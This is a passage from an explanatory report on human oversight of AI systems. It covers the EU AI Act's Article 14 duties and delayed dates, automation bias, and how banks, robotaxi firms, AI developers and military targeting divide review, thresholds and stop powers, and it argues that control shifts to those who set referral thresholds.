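Institutional review also helps with Elish's problem, but only if reviewers have as much power as responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the AI, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing work down. An organization that won't provide those conditions has weak grounds for blaming the reviewer.

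### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's main legal requirement for human oversight of AI, Article 14 of the AI Act, covers high-risk systems but doesn't apply yet. It was postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit assessment, apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from August 2, 2028.

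European standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards explaining how companies can comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's plan to wait until the standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm adds that a significant design change after the relevant date brings an older system under the full rules. A bank that leaves its existing credit model unchanged may therefore avoid those rules for longer than one that improves its model.

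The law, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts most of the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. It may build some safeguards into the system and leave others to the deployer, the organization that uses it. The safeguards must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

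The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

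Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. A provider could satisfy it with a mixture of thresholds, exception handling and a stop button. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum work if the law considers the double check disproportionate.

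Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see the AI's reasons and reject any recommendation, and the researchers had warned them that the generic model could lead them to discriminate. They had several of the abilities that Article 14 lists, but they still didn't prevent discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act. Being aware of a bias is a much lower standard than resisting it, and a provider could meet it by mentioning the bias in training.

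The article could be read more strictly, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Regulators could ask for evidence of that, such as tests with planted errors. DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and analyse the patterns, which would provide some of that evidence. Until the standards are published, nobody can be sure how much will be enough.

The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't govern how long an analyst must spend on a target.

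### Where the cases fit

| Case | Goals and thresholds | Per-case review | Exceptions | Later audit and power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Company engineers decide when a car asks for help | None for ordinary driving | Remote assistants advise, but a Waymo car can reject the advice | Team leads at Tesla audit help requests, and regulators oversee recalls |
| Banks' models | The bank records what each model is for and where it must not be used | Not part of model validation | Lending staff can judge unclear applications | Validators compare predictions with results, and auditors check the validators |
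| AI developers | Executives approve releases under a safety policy | AI monitors read agents' sessions, and people read few | Staff investigate flagged sessions | Responders can pause runs, while outside evaluators can only report |
| Military targeting | Commanders set the rules of engagement | Analysts and commanders approve targets | Largely the same as per-case review | Analysts assess damage and operators can switch off a failing algorithm, but nobody can undo a strike |

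Only the military example depends mainly on people reviewing each case. It is also the only one in which an enemy tries to deceive the system, and its reviewers may have the least time. The other organizations let most outputs take effect without a person seeing them first, and rely on good thresholds and on finding mistakes early enough to limit the harm.

Banks probably have the best-developed form of audit, and they also keep people to review unclear loan applications. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found in its study of lending that human judgment was indispensable for ambiguous cases. AI developers have stronger powers to stop a system, but they are less able to tell when they should, because they have no record like loan defaults to check their predictions against.

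Waymo's remote assistants have the least power of the people who handle exceptions, because the car can override them. That may be sensible if the car has a better view of the street, but it means a person in the loop doesn't always make the final decision.

### Has control moved to the people who set thresholds?

If most outputs never reach a reviewer, the people who decide which ones do may have more control than all the reviewers together. Suppose the insurer's system prefers the wrong answer for 24,000 of the 120,000 claims it refers, and handlers correct 60% of those errors. A manager then halves the number of referrals, so the system settles the 60,000 least doubtful claims itself. If it gets 6,000 of them wrong, 3,600 errors that handlers would have corrected now reach customers. To make up for that change, handlers would have to correct 80% of the errors in the claims they still receive.

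The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives this argument some support. The people who chose the generic model's inputs turned a mild preference for women into discrimination against them, and hundreds of professionals with full power to override the model didn't prevent it. Removing two inputs in advance helped women more than the reviewers did. But control shifted only partly, because the professionals still often departed from the advice, and their own preferences had as much influence with an AI as without one.

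The Los Angeles court is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The law fixes the requirements, and a person decides every case. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment. The law students applied the same requirements and rejected 73% of defective requests without AI and 82% with it. The comparison included only 11 defective requests, but outcomes differed with the reviewers' time and tools even though the rules were the same.

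People who set confidence thresholds also control less than they may think if the system's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that, given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the model's stated confidence identified the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested 260 combinations of confidence measures and human answers for deciding when to trust the person instead of the AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average slightly worse than using the better of the two alone.

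Referral can still concentrate the AI's errors among the cases people review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions that the researchers passed to people. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not raise it significantly where the AI was wrong. A threshold can send the right cases to a reviewer who then fails to correct them, so control by threshold and control by reviewer depend on each other.

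*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight of public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and recommends recording who justified the system's assessment, who can scrutinize it and what triggers action. Its experiment was exploratory, covering one model and one task but no reviewers. A firm could test the argument better by changing its referral threshold in one region and its reviewers' time or tools in another, then counting how many final decisions changed in each.

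Reviewers keep more control if they can also act outside the categories that somebody else defined. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including whether overseers can override outputs beyond predefined exceptional cases. A recruiter who may open any rejected application has some protection against a badly set threshold, which careful reading of the system's shortlist alone cannot provide.

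The authority to stop is the main limit on the people who set thresholds, and it works only if the auditor gets information independently of them. If the insurer's head of claims sets the referral rate and also chooses which settled claims the validators recheck, the validators may never see the errors that the referral rate lets through. A random sample that the head of claims can't change would show them those errors, and the power to suspend automatic refusals would let them act on what they found.
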